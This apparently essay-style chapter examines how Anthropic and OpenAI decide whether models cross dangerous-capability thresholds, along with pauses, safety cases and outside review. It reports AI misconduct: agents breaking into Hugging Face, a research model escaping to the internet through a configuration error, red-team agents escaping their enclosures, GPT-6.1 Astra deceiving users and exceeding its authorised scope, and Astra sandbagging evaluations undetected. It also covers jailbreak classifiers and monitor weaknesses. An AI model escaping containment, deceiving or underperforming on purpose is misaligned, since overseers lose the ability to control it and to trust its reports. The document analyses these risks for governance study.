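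That next model, Claude Opus 4, clearly outperformed its predecessor on some of the weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, although none of this evidence showed that a novice would succeed with the model's help. The less capable Claude Sonnet 4 improved more modestly, and Anthropic judged that it did not approach the threshold.

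The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, language models that read what users ask and what Claude answers, and block a narrow range of harmful information. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that reliably get past its protections. A novice would need help many times over a long project, so a jailbreak that works only once would be of little use. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect Claude's weights. One limits how fast data can leave its systems, so a file as large as the weights would take a long time to steal.

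These measures require some extra computing power, which Anthropic called moderate, and sometimes block legitimate questions. Vetted organisations can get exemptions. Looking back in February 2026, Anthropic described the cost to the company as reasonable.

Anthropic had said it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further tests showed that the model fell short of the threshold. Nine months later it still described its evidence on biological risk as ambiguous, and it had kept improving the ASL-3 safeguards. Evaluation lag probably helps to explain why Anthropic never made that change. Once a stronger model is on sale, a company gains little by proving that last year's model was harmless, because the successor needs the safeguards anyway. A provisional precaution can therefore become permanent without anyone settling the question that prompted it. The burden is small when the precaution is a set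 of classifiers that block a narrow range of answers, but it would be much larger for a halt.

Even though Anthropic treated Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model, it still had to rule out a capability. Its policy required it to determine that the model did not need the stricter ASL-4 protections, and Anthropic reported that it had done so.

### OpenAI's "High" models

In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI outlined stronger safeguards and more testing with outside experts. The following month it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use a computer on a person's behalf, and treated it as High in biology. In the system card, the safety report published with the product, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it activated the safeguards for High models anyway. As with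 Claude, such safeguards also burden people with legitimate questions about biology.

OpenAI prepared to take the same step in cybersecurity before it had a particular model to announce. Bloomberg's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (2025) reported in December that the company was assuming new models could reach the High level. It was training them to handle harmful requests safely and planned an advisory council of experienced cyber defenders. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

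OpenAI had good reason to expect the threshold to matter soon. By August it had assessed a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. That assessment supports the decision to prepare early, but it does not establish that GPT-5.3-Codex had crossed the threshold six months before. Similarly, a later model's strength can show that the precaution for ChatGPT agent was timely, but not what level ChatGPT agent itself had reached.

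### GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI faced the same question about its next level, Critical. Under its framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had said this threshold sounded extremely high. A model met the threshold less than 17 months after OpenAI published it.

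On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in its model Astra. The first evidence came from expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, according to the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring the model wherever it acted as an agent, including during training.

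OpenAI's monitoring has a small rule-out standard of its own. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. It also reports that the stricter security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

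On 1 September the company confirmed that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training.
- Testers therefore built a new set from 20 serious flaws, disclosed more recently, in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.
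- In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. In a well-protected operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

This evidence is far stronger than that behind the three earlier decisions, because testers saw the model do much of what the threshold describes. It still leaves some room for judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, while the published expert tests cover one browser and one operating system. OpenAI based its conclusion on all the evidence, as its framework allows.

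OpenAI went ahead with the release despite the confirmation. Its *Safety overview* (2026) announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the company was first unable to rule out the Critical level. By then, OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and limited access to its most advanced cyber functions. It had also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which left other safeguards to handle the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI judged that the safeguards together reduced the risk enough for release, and it accepted that they would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

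### What the policies require

Anthropic's 2025 policy required the higher protections if a model reached a threshold, or "if we have not yet determined" that it was sufficiently far below it. An inconclusive result was therefore enough to make the protections compulsory.

The clause depended on what "sufficiently far" meant. An earlier version of the policy had tried to set the margin as a sixfold "scaling buffer" between what Anthropic had tested and what would be dangerous. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques did not allow it to predict the buffer with confidence. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead. If nobody can measure the margin, the company has to rely a good deal on its own judgement when it rules a capability out.

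On its face, OpenAI's framework requires a positive finding, because it calls for safeguards when a model "reaches" a capability threshold. The first tests have "indicative thresholds", which are scores set in advance that suggest a model may have reached the capability threshold. If a model scores below them, the company's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks the capability. The group can also ask for more evidence from slower work, such as expert testing or laboratory studies.

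Other passages of the framework lean towards a rule-out standard. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, and starts work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold. If a model underperforms on purpose, testers must either overcome this or assume a cautious upper bound on its ability. OpenAI went further than the basic requirement with ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, since it had not found that either model reached the High level.

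OpenAI sets thresholds only for capabilities that meet five criteria, including that the capability could plausibly lead to severe harm and that it can be measured. It puts other capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself and resist being shut down, in a research category with weaker duties. Requiring measurability is practical, because a threshold that nobody can test would be hard to apply. But it also means that the risks for which evaluations lag furthest behind capabilities may get the least protection.

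The companies themselves decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, an advisory group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members and can act without its advice, though the board can reverse their decision. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, has been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers.

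Once a company adds safeguards, it has to judge whether they are good enough, but the standard of proof is vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says it is very unclear how much assurance against misuse would suffice. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It does not state how small the remaining risk must be. OpenAI may also weaken its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with less protection, but it must acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully.

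OpenAI's framework is also unclear about whether development must halt when the company cannot rule out the Critical level. It requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI knew only that it could not rule out that level for Astra. If the halt requires a positive finding, it did not apply until 1 September, when OpenAI published its account of the safeguards. If being unable to rule out the level is enough, OpenAI should have stopped all further development of Astra on 7 August unless it had already specified the safeguards.

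OpenAI took a middle course, stopping the work that fell short of its new controls and continuing the rest. It could argue that the controls it listed on 7 August were the specification. Eleven days later, however, it said it had defined stronger requirements and had only started to put them in place. In its framework, OpenAI had also anticipated an update before any model became Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August.

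### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an AI research and development threshold, which its 2025 policy defined as the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. But the company conceded that confidently ruling out the threshold, as its policy required, was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. The report resembled the "affirmative case" about dangerous goals that the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

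Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The earlier version had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the new version dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

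The new policy lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do and, separately, those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. The company sets public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress, but these goals are not "hard commitments". Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which describes its models' capabilities, the relevant threat models and the safeguards, and assesses the overall risk. Outside experts must review the report in certain circumstances, though in February none of the company's models yet required this.

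Anthropic gave three reasons: its tests had left some models in a "zone of ambiguity", which made it hard to persuade others to act; the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth; and the later safety levels might demand protections that no company could build alone. For the last, it cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the higher levels loosely enough to meet easily, but it said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

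The third reason is the most persuasive. If no company can build the required protections, a company that promises not to proceed without them is promising to stop indefinitely while its rivals continue, which prevents less harm than a stop that binds everyone. The ambiguity of the tests is a weaker reason for dropping the pledge. It explains why Anthropic could not convince governments, but the purpose of a rule-out standard is to settle what a company does when its tests are ambiguous.

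Transformer, an AI policy publication, titled its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The main objection is that a commitment made in advance matters most when it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic removed the pledge before reaching the higher levels, where keeping it would have been hardest. Some readers also found the new text unclear about pausing. In April, Anthropic answered in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, even if the policy did not require it to. A company with no policy has the same freedom, and outsiders cannot hold Anthropic to it as they could to the old pledge.

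Anthropic made two more updates that spring. Version 3.2 gave the trust its new powers over outside reviews, and version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's summaries, neither update restored the pledge.

The nonbinding goals have had some effect. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one of them almost three months early by building an automated system for finding jailbreaks in its safeguards against biological weapons and comparing it with the efforts of the hundreds of people it pays to report such flaws. But Anthropic sets these goals, judges whether it has met them and can modify them, so although they can encourage it to do more, they cannot oblige it to stop.

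### When companies stopped

In all four cases, from Claude Opus 4 to GPT-6 Astra, the companies responded mainly by adding safeguards. As the calculation with three options suggested, safeguards can be worthwhile even when the probability of danger is too low to justify a halt. But in the second half of 2026, both companies also stopped or delayed some of their work. Several of these pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.

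| What stopped | What prompted it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | The Hugging Face incident in July | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning | The incident and the possible Critical level of Astra | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | A research model gained limited internet access in September | 11 days, until 1 October |
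| OpenAI's public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI needed more time to meet its safety standards | Still held back on 18 November |
| Early training of Anthropic's next model | A precaution, with no particular incident | Six weeks, from November to January |

The first two pauses halted only part of OpenAI's training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the largest runs stayed on hold while smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems from the internet and to extend its monitoring, which had not previously covered all training runs with tools.

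These measures did not prevent the next escape, in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models altogether. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company then had teams of AI agents attack its research environment. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from their enclosures, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before resuming training.

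The pause therefore produced evidence as well as preventing harm, which is the best argument for a short halt, but the evidence was limited. OpenAI reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether they could do so with more effort. Three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research disclosed several further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one of them could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

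GPT-6.1 Astra is a different kind of counterexample, because OpenAI withheld the finished model from the public. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope during those tests. OpenAI was again responding to something the model had done, not to a capability that testers had failed to rule out.

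OpenAI's fullest halts thus followed positive evidence that its containment had failed or that a model had overstepped its limits. When OpenAI merely could not exclude the Critical level for Astra, it paused only the work that fell short of its new controls. This difference is reasonable, because a company can respond to doubts about what a model might help users do by adding safeguards between the model and those users. If a model has just escaped from its test environment, the safeguards have failed, and the company cannot rely on them while it finds out why. But this also means that the fullest halts have mostly come after something went wrong.

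Even a confirmed Critical capability has not usually led to a halt. On 5 November OpenAI gave a few approved customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model designed to find and attack software weaknesses. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that the model helped develop working attacks for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The company planned to extend access within weeks to all customers approved for its most advanced security work. Defenders need to find the same flaws as attackers, so the dangerous capability was also the product's purpose. OpenAI therefore restricted who could use the model instead of what it could do.

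### After the pauses

By mid-November OpenAI had made some of its emergency measures routine. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company trains frontier models without live internet access. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to customers. The company has also introduced safety cases. These requirements put more of the burden of proof on those who want a model to advance, though OpenAI still runs the process. Its advisory group "may" review the decisions, and the board's safety committee may oversee them.

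Anthropic's delay is the clearest example of a company pausing without having found a dangerous capability. On 30 November, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had paused general releases of new advanced models. It had also moved the start of its next model's training from November to January, to give itself time to reassign technical staff to safety and better protect its model weights. Amodei described the six-week delay as proactive and not a response to any security or safety risk. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones, to slow AI systems' improvement of their own successors.

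Nine months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic slowed down voluntarily, at what Amodei called considerable expense and less than two weeks after its shares began trading. This is evidence against the prediction that a company without a binding commitment would never stop. It does less to address the worry behind that prediction, because Anthropic chose when to delay and for how long, and no test result obliged it to act.

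In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends slowing AI development but calls stopping or pausing it infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the technology's benefits are great, and that careful developers can make the risks very small. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. That condition puts the burden of proof on those who think safe development is impossible, although individual models at Anthropic may face a stricter rule.

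Amodei believes that a leading company can draw its rivals towards better safety practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it. In thezvi's view, Anthropic's lead also encourages rivals to build superintelligence faster, and even its best practices are still badly inadequate. Amodei thinks a leader has more influence, but he accepts that the strategy works to some extent for a company that is not in front. This weakens the argument that a company should not pause because it would lose its lead.

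OpenAI has meanwhile proposed that all leading developers carry the same burden of proof. According to RBC-Ukraine, on 1 December the company called for developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, so that cautious developers do not lose out commercially. It cited its own September pause, which it carried out despite the competitive disadvantage. Developers would first have to show that people can monitor a system's behaviour well enough. Tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that this may be getting harder. OpenAI found the model less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and when testers pushed it to underperform on evaluations without being caught, it succeeded.

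## Requiring developers to argue that a system is safe

A developer that has to demonstrate adequate safeguards must explain why its test scores, together with everything else it knows, show that the system is safe enough. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries present such explanations as safety cases, and AI developers have begun to adopt the method.

### The parts of a safety case

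In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) set out an early form of the proposal for AI. The developer writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model. A reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator then decides. Everyone assumes that the system is unsafe unless the developer makes a convincing argument to the contrary, so the developer carries the burden of proof. The case consists of:

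- a top claim about how safe the system is
- a setting, which specifies who can use the system, how, and with which safeguards
- sub-claims that together imply the top claim
- evidence for the sub-claims
- stated doubts, meaning the assumptions behind the case and the developer's confidence in each claim

A framework such as OpenAI's applies to all of a company's models, while a safety case concerns one system in one setting. In a safety case, a developer that reports its model stayed below a capability threshold must also justify the threshold by arguing that a model below it is safe enough to release in the planned way. Stein-Perlman found this kind of explanation mostly missing from companies' reports in 2025.

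Safety cases spread after a series of industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, companies had mostly followed fixed rules about product design, and critics objected that a company could obey the rules without assessing the safety of its system as a whole. A safety case leaves the developer free to choose its methods, which suits a technology that changes quickly but makes a safety case harder to check than a list of rules. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that some critics think safety cases create a false sense of assurance. They also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

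### A sketch for the novice's virus

The sample case in *Safety cases for frontier AI* defines an unacceptable risk as at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 or more people. A developer could use the same limit in a safety case about the novice's virus.

| Part | Content | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Releasing the model adds less than 1 in 10 million a year to the chance that a novice's virus kills 1,000 people | Nobody can measure so small a probability directly |
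| Setting | Customers use the model on the company's servers for a year, with safeguards on | Someone steals the model, or new software makes it more capable |
| Sub-claim 1 | The company knows what help a novice would need | Its experts overlook something |
| Sub-claim 2 | The model cannot give that help | It passes the quick tests, and the only large trial used older models |
| Sub-claim 3 | If it can, the safeguards keep novices from getting the help | Attackers succeed where testers failed |
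| Sub-claim 4 | The company would notice a failure in time to correct it | A contagious virus may leave too little time |
| Stated doubts | The company's confidence in each claim, and what would change its mind | It leaves out the doubts that matter most |

The company needs sub-claims 1 and 4, and either 2 or 3, to be true. If it is 95% sure of each of these three requirements, and they are independent, it can be only about 86% (0.95³) sure that all three hold. To be 95% sure of the whole, it would have to be about 98% sure of each. Needing only one of sub-claims 2 and 3 partly makes up for this, but both depend on sub-claim 1, so a single oversight in sub-claim 1 could defeat both.

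The top claim is extremely demanding. On Righetti's central estimates, AI that greatly widened access to virus-making would add 0.85 percentage points to the annual chance of an epidemic. To stay within the limit, the company would have to show that the chance of its model having that effect, despite the safeguards, is below

10⁻⁷ / 0.0085 ≈ 0.000012, or about 1 in 85,000.

On paper, the company could meet this limit. If each expert campaign has a 60% chance of exposing a dangerous model, 13 independent campaigns that find nothing would reduce a 50% chance of danger to below the limit. But the company could be wrong about the 60% or about the independence. If there is a 1% chance of such a mistake, and a 10% chance that the model is dangerous if so, the total risk is 1 in 1,000, about 85 times the limit. A careful reviewer would probably reject the case for this reason, even if every campaign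 found nothing. The company could then restrict deployment, for instance to verified researchers, or argue for a less strict limit.

### When the model may be capable

Buhl and colleagues expected developers to rely on the inability argument for current systems. Once a model may have the dangerous capability, they suggest that the developer instead argue either that its safeguards are effective or that the model will not use its capabilities to cause catastrophic harm. They warned in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to give reliable assurance about such systems.

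A developer who argues that safeguards prevent misuse has to show that they cover the dangerous kinds of help, withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, and keep doing so for as long as the model is available. The developer also has to show that nobody can obtain the model without the safeguards, which is impossible for an open-weight model. The advantage of this argument is that the developer can test the safeguards on the product people use, so a slow trial of novices matters less.

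Safeguards are harder to test than capabilities because the result depends on opponents as well as on the model. Suppose 100 experts each try to get past the safeguards and all fail. By the rule of three, the true success rate for such experts could still be about 3%. At that rate, if 200 people of similar skill tried over the next year, about six could succeed, and any of them could tell others how. A weakness may also appear after the tests, when the company changes its software or attackers learn something new. The company therefore has to keep retesting its safeguards, whereas a finding that a model could not do something stays true unless somebody improves the model.

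The model's dispositions, or what it tends to do when it has the chance, matter less for the novice's virus, where a person intends the harm, but they matter a great deal for agents like those that broke into Hugging Face without being asked to attack. The developer of such a system has to show that it will not misuse its abilities, even in situations unlike those in its tests.

Apollo Research has agreed to examine an argument of this kind at OpenAI. It will assess four claims, as reported by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

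1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. People could detect the reasoning behind it.

Claims 2 and 3 are null results, and they are convincing only if claim 4 is true, because a model that concealed its reasoning could produce the same results. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra reveals less incriminating information than its predecessor casts some doubt on claim 4. Claim 1 rests on training records, which assessors can search for bad incentives without waiting for the model to misbehave. But even complete records may not show what the model learned.

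Real use can also expose tendencies that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the failures, and later restored limited access. This is a sensible way to improve the tests as long as the first failures are small.

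Evidence about a model's dispositions can reveal a problem more easily than it can rule one out. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was not always honest with users about what it had done. A better score would not have shown that it was honest in every situation. OpenAI wrote in November that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research, so it also relies heavily on restricting what its models can access.

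### What AI safety cases have left out

Safety engineers have objected to how AI researchers adapted safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that Buhl, Clymer and their co-authors justify safety cases for AI by citing their use in other industries. That justification fails if AI researchers leave out the techniques those industries use.

The most important omission is evidence from the whole life of the system. British nuclear engineers formally introduced safety cases in 1965. They and their successors in other fields begin a case during development and maintain it until they retire the system. AI researchers have concentrated on the decision to release. Feakins and colleagues argue that, in AI researchers' cases, a model counts as safe because its developer could not find anything wrong with it at the end of development. An aircraft is safe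 to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because it stayed in the air during tests.

In the example of the novice and the virus, a full safety case would begin before the model existed. The developer might explain how it changed the training to limit the model's knowledge of biological weapons, and what its managers considered before choosing a new design. Feakins and colleagues also want evidence about the organisation itself. They criticise a research agenda for implying that an organisation's culture matters only in cases for weak systems. They argue that people may depend on careful organisations even more when a system is powerful and opaque.

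They also find missing steps in the arguments. For example, the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues gives test results as evidence for the broad claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but doesn't explain why the results should support that claim.

A case with these gaps may become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already wanted to do. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is meant to collect evidence about risk throughout development.

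The criticism of the missing evidence is persuasive, but that evidence would help AI developers less than it helps aircraft makers. An engineer can calculate how a stronger part changes the chance that a wing will fail, but a developer that removes dangerous biology from the training data still has to test whether the model can work it out from what remains. That test faces the same difficulties as any attempt to prove that a model can't do something. Records of careful development are still worth having, because a reviewer can use them to find risks that the final tests did not cover.

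### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI has accepted part of the argument for starting earlier. It wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The timing matters because the Hugging Face agents did their damage during an internal evaluation, so a safety case written for a public release would have come too late.

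Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star". It doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest description of OpenAI's process. The training team argues that its approach to alignment, containment and monitoring is adequate. Another employee then writes a dissent, after looking for flaws in the argument and independently assessing the risk, and the training team must respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the training run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, the company should immediately begin its plan for pausing the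 affected runs.

The veto works somewhat like a rule-out standard, since one unconvinced reviewer can stop the run. But everyone with a veto is a senior employee of a company that loses money when training stops. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would ideally give the board and the technical staff a veto too. He thinks the guidelines are a large improvement if OpenAI fully implements them, but he does not think they would be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries that developers will work through a list of known risks, which cannot cover a risk that nobody has thought of.

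In September, OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice and had not finished the framework that would codify them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that they cover reinforcement learning but not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, from May, applies mainly to released models and only in some cases to internal ones. The safety reviews OpenAI described in November cover the step between training and release, so its later process is more complete than either document.

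### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's Risk Reports resemble safety cases, but they assess how high the risk is and do not have to reach a particular conclusion. By contrast, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, the "affirmative case" in the company's 2025 policy had to explain how the company had reduced the risks from misaligned goals "to acceptable levels".

This encourages more honesty, because a company that must argue for safety has a reason to leave out contrary evidence, but it is also a weaker duty. Anthropic commits to publishing the reports regularly and to addressing the gaps between its own measures and those it recommends for the whole industry. Its February announcement does not require an automatic halt after a bad assessment, so Anthropic could report a serious risk on time and still carry on.

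The rules for external review are stricter than the rest. When a review is required, the reviewers must be experts in AI safety research, have incentives to be open and honest about Anthropic's position, and have no major conflicts of interest. They see the report with few or no redactions and publish a review of the company's reasoning and decisions. The public version may omit material for legal, intellectual property, public safety or privacy reasons. Anthropic appoints the reviewers, subject to the powers of its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

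| | OpenAI's training guidelines | Anthropic's Risk Reports |
|---|---|---|
| When | Before starting or continuing a frontier reinforcement-learning run | Every three to six months |
| What the company must produce | An argument that the run is safe | An assessment of its models' overall risk |
| Who challenges it | A colleague who writes a dissent | Outside experts, in certain circumstances |
| What can follow | A senior leader vetoes the run | The public learns about the gaps |

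OpenAI's process can stop the company from going ahead, but insiders make the decision. Anthropic's process brings in outsiders, who can criticise the company but can't stop it. A developer could combine the two by giving outside reviewers its safety case before a decision and requiring their agreement to go ahead.

### Whether the burden really moves

Both companies now have to argue that their systems are safe, which the arrangement Wasil criticised in 2023 did not require. But the developer still writes the argument, selects the evidence and may decide what risk is acceptable, so it could formally bear the burden of proof without ever failing to meet it.

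Independent review is the usual answer, and its value depends on how much access the reviewers get. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering them source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with its researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. This is far more than a reader of a published report gets, but less than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

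The limits affect what the assessors can establish. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve each member of a team and choose which staff they speak to. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety group, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the staff's internal messages. She values talking to employees because employees can tell assessors what the assessors have missed. OpenAI answers that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects its relationships with them to deepen.

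Transluce comes closest to reviewing a safety case, because it will see OpenAI's safety-case documents while it examines the company's alignment tests. But thezvi notes that Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks and that Transluce cannot publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

Apollo negotiated better terms for publication. Its team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, which will list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. When OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Readers can then draw a negative inference, as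 a court does about missing evidence, although they may not learn what the evidence was.

Reviewers also need time, because a company could give them every file it has and still overwhelm them. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, they warned that these agents have significantly worse judgement than human researchers, and Greenblatt found the agents' results often wrong or overconfident.

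A written counter-argument, such as the dissent in OpenAI's process, can help reviewers find the weak points in a safety case. It also makes it harder for a company to omit an awkward result, if the dissenter knows about it. Clymer and colleagues had similarly suggested that a reviewer read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that engineers devised risk cases to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the method. This objection applies more to writing two separate documents than to including the best counter-argument in one.

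A safety case can record that somebody inside the company disagreed, but it cannot make the company act on that dissent or make the chief scientist use a veto. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, and resigned because he thought AI companies were not nearly careful enough. Thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes him urging people to look beyond specific rules and laws to the culture of the companies.

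The remaining weakness is that the limit on acceptable risk is unstated. Suppose a developer shows that its model adds at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe a year. The model passes if the limit is 1 in 10,000 but fails if it is 1 in 10 million. OpenAI has pledged to slow or stop work that would pose an "unacceptable safety risk", but neither that phrase nor its framework gives a figure. If the company chooses the limit after seeing the evidence, it can always choose one that its model meets.

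Setting a number in advance would prevent this, though the sketch for the novice's virus shows that such a number means little when nobody can measure the risk. A developer can also set limits that testers can check. It might declare, for example, that its case lapses if more than one expert campaign in 20 gets past the safeguards, or if a trial finds that the model doubles novices' success. Outsiders could then see when the developer's case no longer holds, although staying within these limits does not prove that the risk is acceptable.

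Limits would be more credible if no single company set them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, and OpenAI's late-November proposal would give all leading developers common thresholds. The proposal suggests determining the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other evaluations, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The Greek technology site InfoCom reports that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures because they come from its internal code, and that OpenAI's chief scientist concedes such figures are hard to compare between companies. OpenAI also did not specify how the thresholds would be enforced or what role governments might play.

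## Who must prove what under the law

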